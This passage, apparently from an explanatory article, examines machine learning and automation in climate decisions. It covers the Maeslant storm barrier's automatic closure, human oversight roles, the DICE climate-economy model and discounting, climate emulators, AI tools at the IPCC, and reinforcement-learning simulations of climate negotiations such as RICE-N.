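# Machine learning as decision support for climate action, and the human oversight of it

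## What does it mean for a machine to support a climate decision?

Decision support is software that provides information or recommendations to the person or public body making a decision. Governments, grid operators, relief agencies and negotiators use it to decide how to cut greenhouse gas emissions and prepare for storms, floods and displacement. Some of this software is decades old and follows rules that engineers wrote. Newer systems often rely on machine learning. In a few places, the software acts on its own while people monitor it.

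Climate action includes mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, as a wind farm does, or removing the gases from the air. Adaptation means reducing the harm from climate change, as a sea wall does. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2022), a long survey of possible uses, covers both, from solar power forecasts to disaster management. It also warns that companies use the same methods to find and extract fossil fuels, and that technology does not replace policy.

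Machine learning methods develop a program's behaviour from data or through trial and error, instead of relying on people to write the rules. To forecast tomorrow's electricity demand, for example, a program uses years of data on past demand and weather. It adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs come close to the recorded demand, then applies those numbers to tomorrow's weather. Programmers don't have to write a rule that cold evenings mean more heating.

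Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a score called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A program for a power grid might earn reward for every minute in which supply matches demand. People choose what the reward measures, and if they leave out the cost of wearing out a battery, for example, training won't teach the program to spare the battery.

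### From a water level to a closed barrier

The Maeslant Barrier stands between the North Sea and the port of Rotterdam. Its two floating gates rest in docks on the banks so that ships can pass. Handling a storm warning there involves the same stages as most climate decisions: data, prediction, recommendation, decision, action and review.

Every ten minutes, a computer system called BOS uses data from weather stations and buoys to predict the water level near Rotterdam and near Dordrecht, a city further inland. According to CGI, the company that built BOS, when the prediction points to a flood, the system works through a series of precautions and, if necessary, starts closing the Maeslant Barrier by itself. *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, gives the threshold for closure as a predicted level of more than 3 metres near Rotterdam or 2.9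 metres near Dordrecht, measured from roughly the average level of the North Sea.

*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how one control system then floods the docks and opens their doors. Another drives the machines that push the gates out into the river, where the gates take in water and sink to the bottom.

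The barrier has no recommendation step. Nobody receives advice to close and then approves it, because the threshold turns the prediction straight into a command. Elsewhere the steps can be hours apart and taken by different people: a forecaster predicts 3.1 metres, an adviser recommends closing, a mayor decides, and a crew works the valves. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Software that stops at a prediction or a recommendation is decision support. BOS, whose Dutch name means "decision and support system", also decides, in the plain sense that its output sets the gates moving without anyone's approval.

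Review is the last link, and it is hard at the barrier because real storms provide so little experience. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen) uses an estimate of one closure in ten years. The builders finished the barrier in 1997, and according to the Netherlands Water Partnership, 21 December 2023 was the first time it had to close at a level as high as 3 metres. Rijkswaterstaat therefore closes the barrier once a year for a test, which interrupts shipping. *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*, a local news report by WOS, gives the interruption for one test as Saturday 12.50 to Sunday 04.25.

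Engineers also review the software's design. Beers and colleagues translated the design document for one of the control systems, 15,000 lines of low-level code, into a mathematical model and used a program to check 40 properties that the system should have, such as when a door counts as open. Thirty-six held immediately, and one proved fundamentally incorrect. The translation also exposed a fault in the document: when pumps malfunction, the system can switch on more pumps than the electricity budget allows. Rijkswaterstaat treats the document as authoritative, but nobody had formally checked it before.

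This kind of review has two limits. First, it works because people wrote the rules and can say what each should do, whereas a machine learning model comes with no comparable specification. Second, a barrier with correct software can still fail if its gates are poorly maintained. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026), a Dutch television report from a weekend of storms in October 2026, reported that Rijkswaterstaat had for the first time rated the state of the country's storm surge barriers as only "moderate".

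A machine can take over one or more of these links. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so most systems have no single level of automation. A flood service, for example, may have automatic buoys, a partly automatic forecast, a human decision and a motorised gate. Even review can be partly automatic, as it was with the 40 properties, although people chose what the program should check.

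CGI says the ministry concluded that a computer would be safer than a person, because a person fails once in every 1,000 decisions and the barrier's safety target allowed a wrong decision to stay open in a storm no more than once in 100,000. This account should be read with some care, because CGI sells such systems and names no study for the human failure rate, which surely depends on the task, the hour and the training. CGI also concedes that tests could not prove the required reliability, since they would have taken at least 2,000 years, so its confidence in BOS has to come from how its engineers designed and inspected the code. Still, the argument is worth considering because it counts against the assumption that a human decision is always safer.

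### Seconds, days, months, decades

How much a person can contribute depends heavily on the time before the action must begin. Climate decisions fall roughly into four time scales.

| Time available | Typical decision | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to hours | How much power each generator on a grid should produce | Alarms and overall plans; at the fast end, no single command |
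| Days | Whether to close a barrier or move people before a storm | The forecast, against fresh measurements and a second model |
| Months | Where to place food, shelter and money before displacement | Data, assumptions and reports from the field |
| Decades | Which path of emission cuts a country should follow | Almost everything except the result |

Power grids are the extreme case because the power that generators produce must equal the power that customers use at every moment. When a cloud crosses a solar farm, something else has to replace the lost power. Grid operators plan for this through scheduling and dispatch, which *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* describes as ranging from fractions of a second to days ahead. An engineer can read tomorrow's schedule and object to it, but she has no time to review a correction that takes effect within a second. People can only examine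 the rule for such corrections beforehand and the record of them afterwards.

A storm leaves more time to review predictions, though less than the word "days" suggests. A system that recalculates every ten minutes produces 144 rounds of predictions a day, and a team on duty can study only some of them closely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI systems might fail, lists speed, complexity and the number of decisions as factors that undermine direct review. The number of decisions matters even when none of them is urgent. A relief official with three months to check one displacement forecast can send someone to look, but if she has 4,000 district forecasts to check in that time, she will probably accept what the map shows.

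A ministry planning decades ahead has years to examine a model, but it cannot yet compare the model's output with what happens. A grid operator who gets the balance wrong, by contrast, finds out at once. *Decision-Making for Managing Climate-Related Risks*, a review of decision tools, accepts that trial and error may be necessary in emergencies but rules it out as a way of holding warming below 2°C. For these long-term decisions, people can check the reasoning behind the model, including which costs it counts, whose losses it leaves out, and what it assumes about technologies that do not exist yet.

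The time scales also nest inside one another. The same review gives the example of an elderly person who cannot leave home and is at risk of heat stroke. A carer can turn up the air conditioning now. The conditions that determine how hot the building gets develop over months and years. Those for the city develop over years and decades, and those for the regional climate over many decades or centuries. Each level can have a target and people working towards it, but the outer levels involve more people, looser connections and slower feedback. The carer knows what she decided, but it is hard to name anyone who decided the temperature of the city.

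### In, on and over the loop

Engineers describe a person's role in an automatic system in terms of a loop, the repeated cycle of measuring and acting. A human *in* the loop must approve each action before it takes effect. A human *on* the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. A human *over* the loop sets the goals and limits and reviews overall performance, but does not intervene in individual actions.

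The United Nations Environment Programme's Methane Alert and Response System notifies governments and companies of major emissions of methane, a strong greenhouse gas, so that they can stop them. Machine learning models flag possible emissions, and at least two analysts independently review every flag, according to an agency publication reported in Jamaica Gleaner's *Earth Today* (2026). Analysts also find emissions that the models missed, and these cases are used to improve the models. It is a good sign that the analysts look beyond what the models flag. It would also help to know how often they reject a flag, since reviewers who never reject one add little but delay.

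The Maeslant Barrier has people on the loop. Rijkswaterstaat writes that the barrier can in principle close without human intervention, but that when the agency expects flooding, an operational team monitors the automatic process and can step in manually. This keeps the speed of automation, but the team must notice quickly, with experience of very few real closures, when a system that nearly always works is about to make a mistake.

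During storm Eleanor, people at the same barrier also acted from over the loop. The news site Dutch Water Sector reported that Rijkswaterstaat lowered the critical level from 3 metres to 2.6, and the automatic system closed the gates. Changing that number was arguably a larger exercise of control than pressing a button would have been. A lower threshold means more closures, each of which holds up ships and, by CGI's account, costs millions of euros, while a higher one means more risk for the people who live behind the gates. A public authority should decide how to balance the two, since that can't be settled with more buoy data.

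### Formal authority and effective control

All three of these positions leave open who decides. Formal authority is the right to make a decision under a law, a contract or an organisation's rules. Effective control is held by whoever's judgement changes the outcome. If a minister signs a flood plan without reading it, she has formal authority, but effective control belongs to the people who drafted the plan, or perhaps to those who built the model they relied on.

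Economists worked this out for human organisations well before machine learning came into it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, imagine a superior and a subordinate who have to choose a project. ("Real authority" is their name for effective control.) The superior can always overrule. But finding out which project is best takes effort, and she succeeds only with probability *E*. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite and gains *B*. If only he is informed, he proposes *his* favourite, which on average is worth α*B* to her, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. If neither is informed, nothing happens. Her expected gain, after subtracting the cost *g*(*E*) of informing herself, is

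*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*).

The middle term covers the case in which the subordinate's choice goes through unchanged, although he has no right to decide anything. This happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. In an invented example, an official studies one case in ten herself (*E* = 0.1) and her adviser has a usable answer in 95% of cases (*e* = 0.95), so the adviser's choice prevails in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of cases. As long as α is above zero, approving an informed proposal serves the official better than guessing, so she isn't being lazy when she approves one. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift control to subordinates in this way, and both are common in control rooms and relief agencies.

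Software fits the subordinate's role imperfectly because it has no career to advance, but its builders chose its objective, and α can stand for how well that objective matches what the public authority wants. The model's assumption that each party learns either everything or nothing is a weaker point. A forecast can be wrong even when it is stated with high confidence, so an official who approves it on the theory that an informed proposal is better than a guess may be approving something no more reliable than a guess. People also tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias, and this would give the machine more control than the formula implies.

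Control can pass to a machine deliberately, or gradually, without anyone changing a rule or choosing to hand it over. The Dutch government handed over the closing decision deliberately and openly. The threshold is public, the agency can change it, and operators keep a manual override. In the gradual case, an official still signs each decision, but she reads a little less each year as the recommendations improve and her caseload grows.

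Whether such an official still has control depends partly on whether she has what she needs to use it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements from earlier work: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (she must not be exhausted, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds that the errors must be detectable, which no amount of diligence can ensure. The duty team at the barrier has the means to intervene, since there is a manual interface. It is much less clear whether the team could tell a wrong forecast of 2.8 metres from a right one at night, with the next forecast ten minutes away.

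People overseeing a machine seem to notice when their role is only nominal. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. These are feelings in a laboratory task, not a real flood or power cut, but they suggest that a nominal role also weakens the sense of responsibility that was part of the reason for involving a person.

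Laws and procedures can name a decision-maker for every climate decision, and many do. It is harder to determine under what conditions that person actually makes the decision, whether they are a grid engineer with seconds to act or a minister with years.

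## How do computer models compare climate policies, and what does machine learning add?

Economists can't use trial and error to plan decades of emission cuts, so they test policies with integrated assessment models, simulations that join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first developed around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version and notes that the US and other governments have used DICE to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does.

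DICE uses only hand-written equations and no machine learning, so a reader can see which parts come from evidence and which from judgement.

### From output to welfare

DICE treats the world as one economy and advances in five-year steps, each with six parts. Most of the parameter values below come from *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), the working paper that preceded the article.

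1. Workers *L* and capital *K* (machines and buildings) produce output, *Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7. Productivity, *A*, grows at a pace that the modellers set in advance.
2. Production causes emissions, *E* = (σ*Y* + *E*₀) × (1 − μ). Here σ is the carbon dioxide per dollar of output, *E*₀ is carbon dioxide from land use, and μ is the share of emissions that policy removes.
3. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the air and traps heat. The extra heating is *F* = 3.93 × log₂(*M*/*M*₁₇₆₅) plus the effect of other gases, where *M* is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air and *M*₁₇₆₅ the amount in 1765. Each doubling of *M* eventually warms the surface by about 3 °C.
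4. Warming of *T* degrees destroys a share of output, Ω = 0.003467 × *T*². At 3 °C the loss is 3.1%.
5. Cutting emissions also costs a share of output, Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6 in 2020 and less in later years. Removing half of all emissions costs 1.8% of output and removing all of them costs 10.9%, so the second half is about five times as expensive as the first.
6. The remainder, *Q* = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)*Y*, goes either to consumption or to investment, which adds to capital in the next step.

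The program then adds up welfare over all periods:

*W* = Σ *L*(*t*) × *U*(*c*(*t*)) × Π(*t*), with *U*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − η) / (1 − η).

Here *c* is consumption per person, and η (φ in the original) determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At the working paper's setting of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth about a third as much to someone with twice the consumption. The discount factor Π(*t*) gives less weight to welfare in later periods. A solver adjusts μ and investment in each period until no further change raises *W*.

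With current policies, warming in the model reaches 3.6 °C in 2100. On the path with the highest *W*, policy removes 39% of emissions in 2050 and 84% in 2100, and warming reaches 2.6 °C. The present value of all future consumption is $120 trillion higher on this path than with current policies, and $107 trillion higher on a path that keeps warming below 2 °C. The gap between the two paths is about 0.2% of the total, much smaller than the effect of changing an assumption. When Barrage and Nordhaus lower the discount rate to 2%, or use a higher estimate of damage, the 2 °C limit also passes the cost-benefit test. *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test* (2020) reached the conclusion in its title with an older version of the same model.

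Analysts can also fix a temperature limit and have the solver find the cheapest way to stay under it, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025) does with a modified DICE model. Politicians then choose the target, and the model is used only to estimate the cost of meeting it. This approach seems more honest when so little is known about climate damage.

### What is a dollar worth in 100 years?

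The discount factor and the curve of *U* together set the rate at which the model marks down future money:

*r* = ρ + η*g*.

The term η*g*, where *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person, reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer and will benefit less from an extra dollar. The parameter ρ reduces the weight given to their welfare simply because they live later. If ρ is zero, a person in 2126 counts as much as a person today. Evidence can correct a forecast of *g*, but it can't settle what ρ should be.

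Suppose two advisers both expect growth of 1.3% a year. Ana sets ρ at 0.1% and η at 1, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Ben sets ρ at 1.7% and η at 2, which gives 4.3%. Climate damage of $1 trillion in 100 years is then worth 1 trillion / 1.014^100, or about $250 billion, today for Ana, and 1 trillion / 1.043^100, or about $15 billion, for Ben. Ana would pay $200 billion now to prevent the damage and Ben would refuse to pay $20 billion, although they agree on every fact about the climate and the economy. Ben's rate is close to the average of 4.2% in the 2016 version of DICE.

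The same effect shows up in the social cost of carbon, the present value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use this figure to decide whether a regulation is worth its cost. Barrage and Nordhaus ran DICE with five constant discount rates:

| Discount rate | Social cost of carbon, 2020 (2019 dollars per tonne) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 485 |
| 2% | 176 |
| 3% | 87 |
| 4% | 49 |
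| 5% | 32 |

Other models give similar results at the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) gives an estimate of $185 with a near-term rate of 2%, when the US government's figure was $51. Its 5–95% range is $44 to $413, which shows that the discount rate isn't the only source of uncertainty.

In the working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus set ρ and η to match market interest rates and returns on capital. They do not offer their discount rate as an ethical opinion, and they compare themselves to a marine biologist who passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. This approach works for forecasting markets but less well for choosing an "optimal" policy, because people who will live in 2126 do not save or borrow in today's markets.

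The published version starts from a risk-free rate of 2% and adds 2.5 percentage points for risk, assuming that investments in cutting emissions share half the risk of the wider economy. More than half of the resulting 4.5% near-term rate therefore depends on one estimate, and Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence for it is thin.

### What the equations leave out

Critics attack the model's treatment of damage most, and Barrage and Nordhaus themselves call damage the thorniest issue in climate economics. Of their 3.1% loss at 3 °C, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies and 1 point comes from a study of tipping points (abrupt changes that are hard to reverse, such as the collapse of an ice sheet). They add the last 0.5 points by judgement, because the published studies mostly leave out extreme events, biodiversity loss, ocean acidification and social unrest. The damage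 formula is also smooth, so harm never jumps suddenly at a threshold. It gives a loss of only 12.5% at 6 °C, and they warn against relying on it above 4 °C.

They have responded by revising the formula and testing alternatives. The damage coefficient has almost doubled since 2016. In a version with a 9% loss at 3 °C of warming, the social cost of carbon is $124 for 2020, compared with $50 on the standard optimal path. Other researchers add effects they think are missing. For example, *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) adds deaths from changing temperatures.

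A second complaint is that DICE doesn't distinguish between rich and poor people who are alive at the same time. Its parameter η makes a dollar count for less when it goes to a richer generation, but within each generation the model has only a world average, so a dollar of lost harvest in Niger counts as much as a dollar of lost rent in Monaco. The modellers point out that taking today's incomes as given does not mean approving of them. A related model, RICE, divides the world into regions, but it still averages over the rich and poor within each region.

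Technological change is arguably a bigger gap than either. In DICE, clean technology gets cheaper on a fixed schedule, whatever governments do. The price of the technology that could replace all fossil fuels falls by 1% a year until 2050 and by 0.1% a year after that. If building solar farms makes the next ones cheaper, early emissions cuts have a benefit that DICE leaves out. Barrage and Nordhaus list this among the omissions "of the greatest importance" but say it is beyond the model's scope. They do defend their high price for the replacement technology, which they took from more detailed energy models.

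Some omissions instead make emissions cuts look cheaper than they would be in practice. In every scenario, for example, all countries take part and charge the same carbon price.

Modellers argue that no model can copy the world, and that a small one shows a trade-off clearly and can be run many times with different assumptions. This is a good argument for using DICE as an aid to thinking, but a weaker one for putting a single dollar figure in a regulation, where few readers will see the list of what the model omits. Some critics go further and argue that such models narrow political choice.

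### Emulators and automated search

Machine learning has so far helped mainly with speed. The most detailed climate simulations take days to weeks per run on a high-performance computer. Integrated assessment models therefore rely on much simpler climate models, but even those are too slow for reinforcement learning, which often needs 10 million steps of trial and error. At 0.4 seconds a step, 10 million steps take 46 days.

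An emulator, a fast model that reproduces the output of a slower one, can remove this bottleneck. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built one for CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model that calculates global temperature from emissions of 40 gases and other pollutants. They started from a middle-of-the-road emission scenario and varied the yearly growth of five kinds of emissions, including methane and carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, by up to 7.5%. They ran CICERO-SCM on 20,000 such pathways and trained a neural network to predict the temperature from the previous 65 years of emissions.

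On pathways outside the training set, the best network had a typical error of about 0.0004 °C. It was about 1,160 times faster than CICERO-SCM when the network ran on a graphics processor and CICERO-SCM on an ordinary one, and about 200 times faster when both ran on ordinary processors. Each step of the full learning simulation, which includes more than the climate, ran 137 times faster.

A small error in temperature could still change the policy advice, so Lassen and colleagues checked for that. In a game with four identical countries and one useful policy, the learning programs settled on the same behaviour with the emulator as with CICERO-SCM. A game with ten different countries was too slow to train on CICERO-SCM, so they took 1,000 emission pathways from the emulator's training run, replayed them through CICERO-SCM and compared how the two models ranked them. The agreement was 0.997,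 where 1 means identical rankings. They do not claim that this proves the policies would be the same.

The tiny error measures the distance from CICERO-SCM, not from the real atmosphere. The team also held CICERO-SCM's internal settings fixed, so the network doesn't capture the uncertainty in those settings. The emulator is reliable only near its training data. By design, the learning programs could change the growth of emissions by at most 5% a year, which kept them inside the 7.5% band. A war that halved a country's emissions within months could be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data.

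The damage formula in the game is the fourth power of temperature times a constant that the researchers chose. The neural network speeds up the part of the calculation that physics already constrains best, but it doesn't settle the disagreements about damage and discounting.

Faster models let a program search through more policies, and reinforcement learning is one way to search. There is little reason to use it for DICE, whose standard run covers 11 scenarios over 500 years and took 12 seconds on a good 2021 desktop computer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) compared learning programs with conventional methods on a series of simulated problems. Exact conventional methods generally did as well or better on the problems where they could run. Learning programs can also settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure, which should concern anyone who has to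 approve the result. They make more sense when many countries with different interests choose at once, as in RICE-N, a simulated climate negotiation.

### Planning for many futures

A model's optimal policy is only as good as its assumptions about the future. As *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) explains, DICE assumes perfect foresight, so it sets savings and emission cuts with full knowledge of what the cuts will cost and how much harm warming will do. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when experts can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or how to value the results, and experts disagree on all three in climate policy.

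In planning under deep uncertainty, officials and the people affected first list possible policies, the outcomes they care about and the things nobody can predict. A computer then tests every policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. An algorithm searches the results for the conditions under which each policy fails, such as when clean technology stays expensive and damage is high. People look at these failures, change the policies and choose among the ones that hold up.

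An invented example shows how this can differ from computing one optimum. The numbers are total costs in billions of dollars, including emission cuts and climate damage.

| Policy | Cost if damage is mild | Cost if damage is severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow cuts | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| Moderate cuts | 35 | 60 | 15 |
| Fast cuts | 55 | 50 | 35 |

A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the future that actually occurs. For example, if damage is severe, slow cuts cost 100 and fast cuts cost 50, so the regret of slow cuts is 50.

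An optimiser needs a probability of severe damage. At 10%, slow cuts have the lowest expected cost (28). Moderate cuts become the best choice above about 27%, and fast cuts above about 67%. If experts' estimates range from 5% to 50%, the best choice depends on which estimate the optimiser uses. Moderate cuts never cost more than 15 above the best choice, which may be a better reason to pick them than their expected cost at any one probability.

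Here too, people make the choice, not the computer. A country that could not survive a cost of 60 would look at the worst outcome instead of the largest regret, and pick fast cuts. The list of futures matters just as much. If planners add a catastrophic future in which slow, moderate and fast cuts cost 300, 150 and 70, minimizing the largest regret also favors fast cuts. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore get it by adding or dropping a future, so outsiders should examine the list as critically as a discount rate.

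By DICE's own numbers, the 2 °C limit is a fairly robust choice, provided that countries cooperate as fully as the model assumes. It loses little if the standard assumptions are right and is beneficial if damage is much higher.

Machine learning is better suited to comparing many policy options than to finding a single optimum. Emulators make thousands of model runs practical, and some newer learning frameworks, such as JUSTICE, which Lassen and colleagues describe, optimize for several objectives at once. People can then choose among options with different strengths.

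### Language models and the research literature

People also have to read the research behind the models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments, relied on more than 700 authors for its last full assessment, which is about 8,000 pages long. According to an IPCC workshop background paper (2026) that the panel has not endorsed, the literature doubles every five to six years. As many new studies are now published each year as the first four assessments covered in total.

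Machine learning classifiers sort tens of thousands of papers into relevant and irrelevant ones, and other programs find related papers that use different words or languages. Climate Policy Radar, a database that uses AI, covers more than 30,000 national laws and policy documents. Large language models, which generate text, can answer questions about the literature. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in a trusted collection, and the language model then writes an answer with links to them.

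The links make an answer easier to check, but the language model can still misread or distort a passage that the search found correctly, as Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues point out in *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (2026). Small changes matter because the IPCC's wording is exact. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%, and a paraphrase can easily lose that meaning.

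Evidence on accuracy is limited. The IPCC paper cites research in which general-purpose language models were overconfident when they assigned the panel's confidence levels, while specialised models missed the finer reasoning behind those levels. It also cites a December 2024 Wellcome Trust report that found a lack of rigorous evaluations of tools for combining research evidence.

Such tools are hard to check by hand. For example, a classifier might sort 50,000 papers and reject 45,000, including 100 that matter. An author who reads 500 of the rejected papers at random will find about one of those 100, and may well conclude that the classifier is working. If the missing papers are mostly in Spanish or from African universities, the assessment will be skewed, and this check would probably not reveal it.

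For its Special Report on Climate Change and Cities, the IPCC lets authors use AI for tasks such as search, translation and organising data if they document and verify the results. They may not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each chapter team must declare its use of AI, and the IPCC's technical staff check the submitted material.

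The background paper justifies human judgement partly by listing things that AI "cannot do", such as judging the quality of a study, and attributes these limits to the systems' basic design. That is a strong claim, given that the paper also describes new designs and capabilities arriving every month. Buck and colleagues give a more convincing reason. The IPCC exists to produce an account of climate science that governments accept, and they accept it partly because hundreds of researchers debated it and government delegates approved the summary line by line. A machine's summary might carry less weight in a negotiation, even if it were more accurate.

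The background paper also raises the practical concern that authors short of time will accept AI output by default. A ban on machine-written text doesn't prevent this, because a classifier has shaped the assessment before an author starts to write.

Any comprehensive AI policy for the IPCC needs the consensus of its member governments. At their October 2026 session, the governments agreed on a new process for using AI in the panel's work, according to an IPCC statement in Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026).

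## Can learning algorithms find climate agreements that countries would keep?

A solver running DICE sets emission cuts for the whole world at once. No real institution has that power, so each country can leave the work to the others. Suppose four identical countries can each pay $3 billion for a cut that prevents $1 billion of damage in every one of the four. If all four pay, each receives $4 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $1 billion. But a country that stays out while the other three pay receives $3 billion in benefits and spends nothing. Each country is $2 billion better off staying out, whatever the others do, so four self-interested governments will all stay out and gain nothing.

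Economists call this free-riding. For countries to keep an agreement, it has to change the payoffs so that each country does better by joining than by staying out. In this example, any penalty above $2 billion for staying out would be enough, if someone could impose it.

The usual way to study such problems is to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no country can gain by changing only its own. *Dynamics of Global Emission Permit Prices and Regional Social Cost of Carbon* (Cai, Malik and Shin, 2023) does this for regions that trade emission permits, and finds warming of 1.7 °C by 2100. But the regions in the model follow emission caps based on the Paris Agreement, so the result doesn't show whether governments would respect those caps.

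Researchers have tried reinforcement learning as an alternative. The simulated countries, called agents, all learn at the same time, and cooperation and free-riding may emerge from training. According to Rawat, this suits negotiation because there is no central planner, each country sees only part of the situation, the others keep changing their behaviour, and the number of possible offers is enormous. One drawback is that training runs with different random starts may produce different results.

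In an early study, *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained a program to act as a single decision-maker for the international community, so there was no negotiation. They used two highly simplified models of the economy and the climate. The smaller model tracks carbon in the air, economic output and accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. At each step the program could tax carbon, subsidise renewables, do both or do nothing. It had to keep carbon under a ceiling and output above $40 trillion a year.

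The program found policies that stayed within both limits, and the timing of the tax and the subsidy was crucial. Strnad and colleagues called this a proof of concept. They wanted to learn which paths exist and did not plan to let the program make real decisions. The study also had only one decision-maker, so it could not address free-riding.

### How RICE-N simulates a negotiation

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, which adds bargaining to RICE, the regional version of DICE. RICE-N became the basis of a competition in which teams designed negotiation rules, called protocols. *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (Dai, 2023), an entry that built its protocol on existing trade groups, reports that the competition version has 27 regions. The regions are fictitious and differ in characteristics such as capital, technology and population.

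A round covers five years and runs as follows.

1. The regions negotiate over how much each will cut its emissions.
2. The simulation removes the actions that would break the resulting agreements. A region that has promised to cut 50% can no longer select 40%. Programmers call this an action mask.
3. Each region chooses how much of its output to save, how much of its emissions to cut, what to import from every other region and what tariff to charge on each region's goods.
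4. The model calculates output, trade, emissions, temperature and climate damage.
5. Each region receives a reward based on consumption per person, which mixes domestic and imported goods. As in DICE, an extra dollar counts for less the richer the recipient is.

One neural network chooses the actions for all the regions, but it receives different data for each. During training, a second component estimates how well a region is likely to do from its current position. Actions that turn out better than the estimate become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

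Step 1 depends on the protocol. In Bilateral Negotiation, each region tells every other region what cut it promises and what cut it wants in return, so 27 regions make 702 offers a round. The recipients accept or reject these offers, and each region must then cut by at least the highest rate in its accepted deals. A region with deals at 20%, 30% and 50% has to cut by at least 50%.

Deals between pairs can fall short when the benefits are spread widely. In the example with four countries, if two pay, each spends $3 billion and receives $2 billion. This is one reason to consider clubs, which Nordhaus proposed. Wozny, Renting and colleagues (2023) designed the Basic Club protocol for the competition and describe it in *AI4GCC*. Regions propose a mitigation level, and those that accept the same level form a club. Members must charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions that do less, and may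 charge only a limited tariff on goods from regions that do as much or more. In their example, a club at level 9 must charge at least 3 on imports from a region at level 7. A club at level 6 may charge at most 2 on imports from a region at level 8.

### What negotiation achieved in the simulation

Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*, compared both protocols with a baseline without negotiation. They report that both significantly reduced warming with a minor drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more equitably. Rawat adds that the two protocols led to materially different outcomes from the same economy, so the negotiation rules themselves affect the result.

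The competition entry by Wozny and colleagues gives figures for the club. Wozny also co-authored the 2025 paper, but these figures come from the earlier version of the simulation.

| Protocol | Warming over 100 years (°C) |
|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.43 |
| Basic Club whose members may break their promises | 3.20 |
| Basic Club whose members can't break their promises | 2.09 |

The binding club lowered warming by 2.34 °C, and the club that allowed defection lowered it by 1.23 °C. Nearly half of the binding club's benefit therefore depended on software that made defection impossible. The club with defection scored best in the model for balancing climate and economy. Wozny and colleagues still recommended the binding club, because they thought the model understated the harm from an extra degree of warming. That seems reasonable, but it is their judgement rather than a result of the simulation.

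The same team criticized RICE-N in a companion paper, also titled *AI4GCC* (2023). Its most serious criticism is that tariffs did not affect the reward of the region they targeted. Tariffs are supposed to penalize regions that stay outside a club, and if they don't lower an outsider's reward, they can't explain why regions joined. Climate damage also had little effect on reward. The team concluded that action masks inflated the results.

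This criticism applies to the 2023 version. According to Rawat, reward in the 2025 version depends on consumption after foreign tariffs, so tariffs may now have a larger effect. He reports that a club enforced by border tariffs sustains itself in the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested.

An agreement can share costs more equitably than the baseline and still be unfair. Wozny and colleagues ran the version with defection 40 times and looked at which regions paid most to cut emissions. Regions with little capital paid slightly more (a correlation of −0.26 between capital and cost), as did regions with less advanced technology (−0.4). Cost was much more strongly correlated with the carbon intensity of a region's economy (0.94). Both papers warn that a uniform tariff could become a tax on developing countries. They discuss redistributing money and sharing technology as remedies, but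 neither was possible in the 2023 simulation.

### Fines instead of locks

Real governments can break their promises, so a simulation would be more informative if its governments could also break theirs and be penalized for it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) allows this in a simulation of four identical countries that act once a year from 2016 to 2085. It adds negotiation to the game that Lassen and colleagues built, and keeps that game's emulator and fourth-power damage formula.

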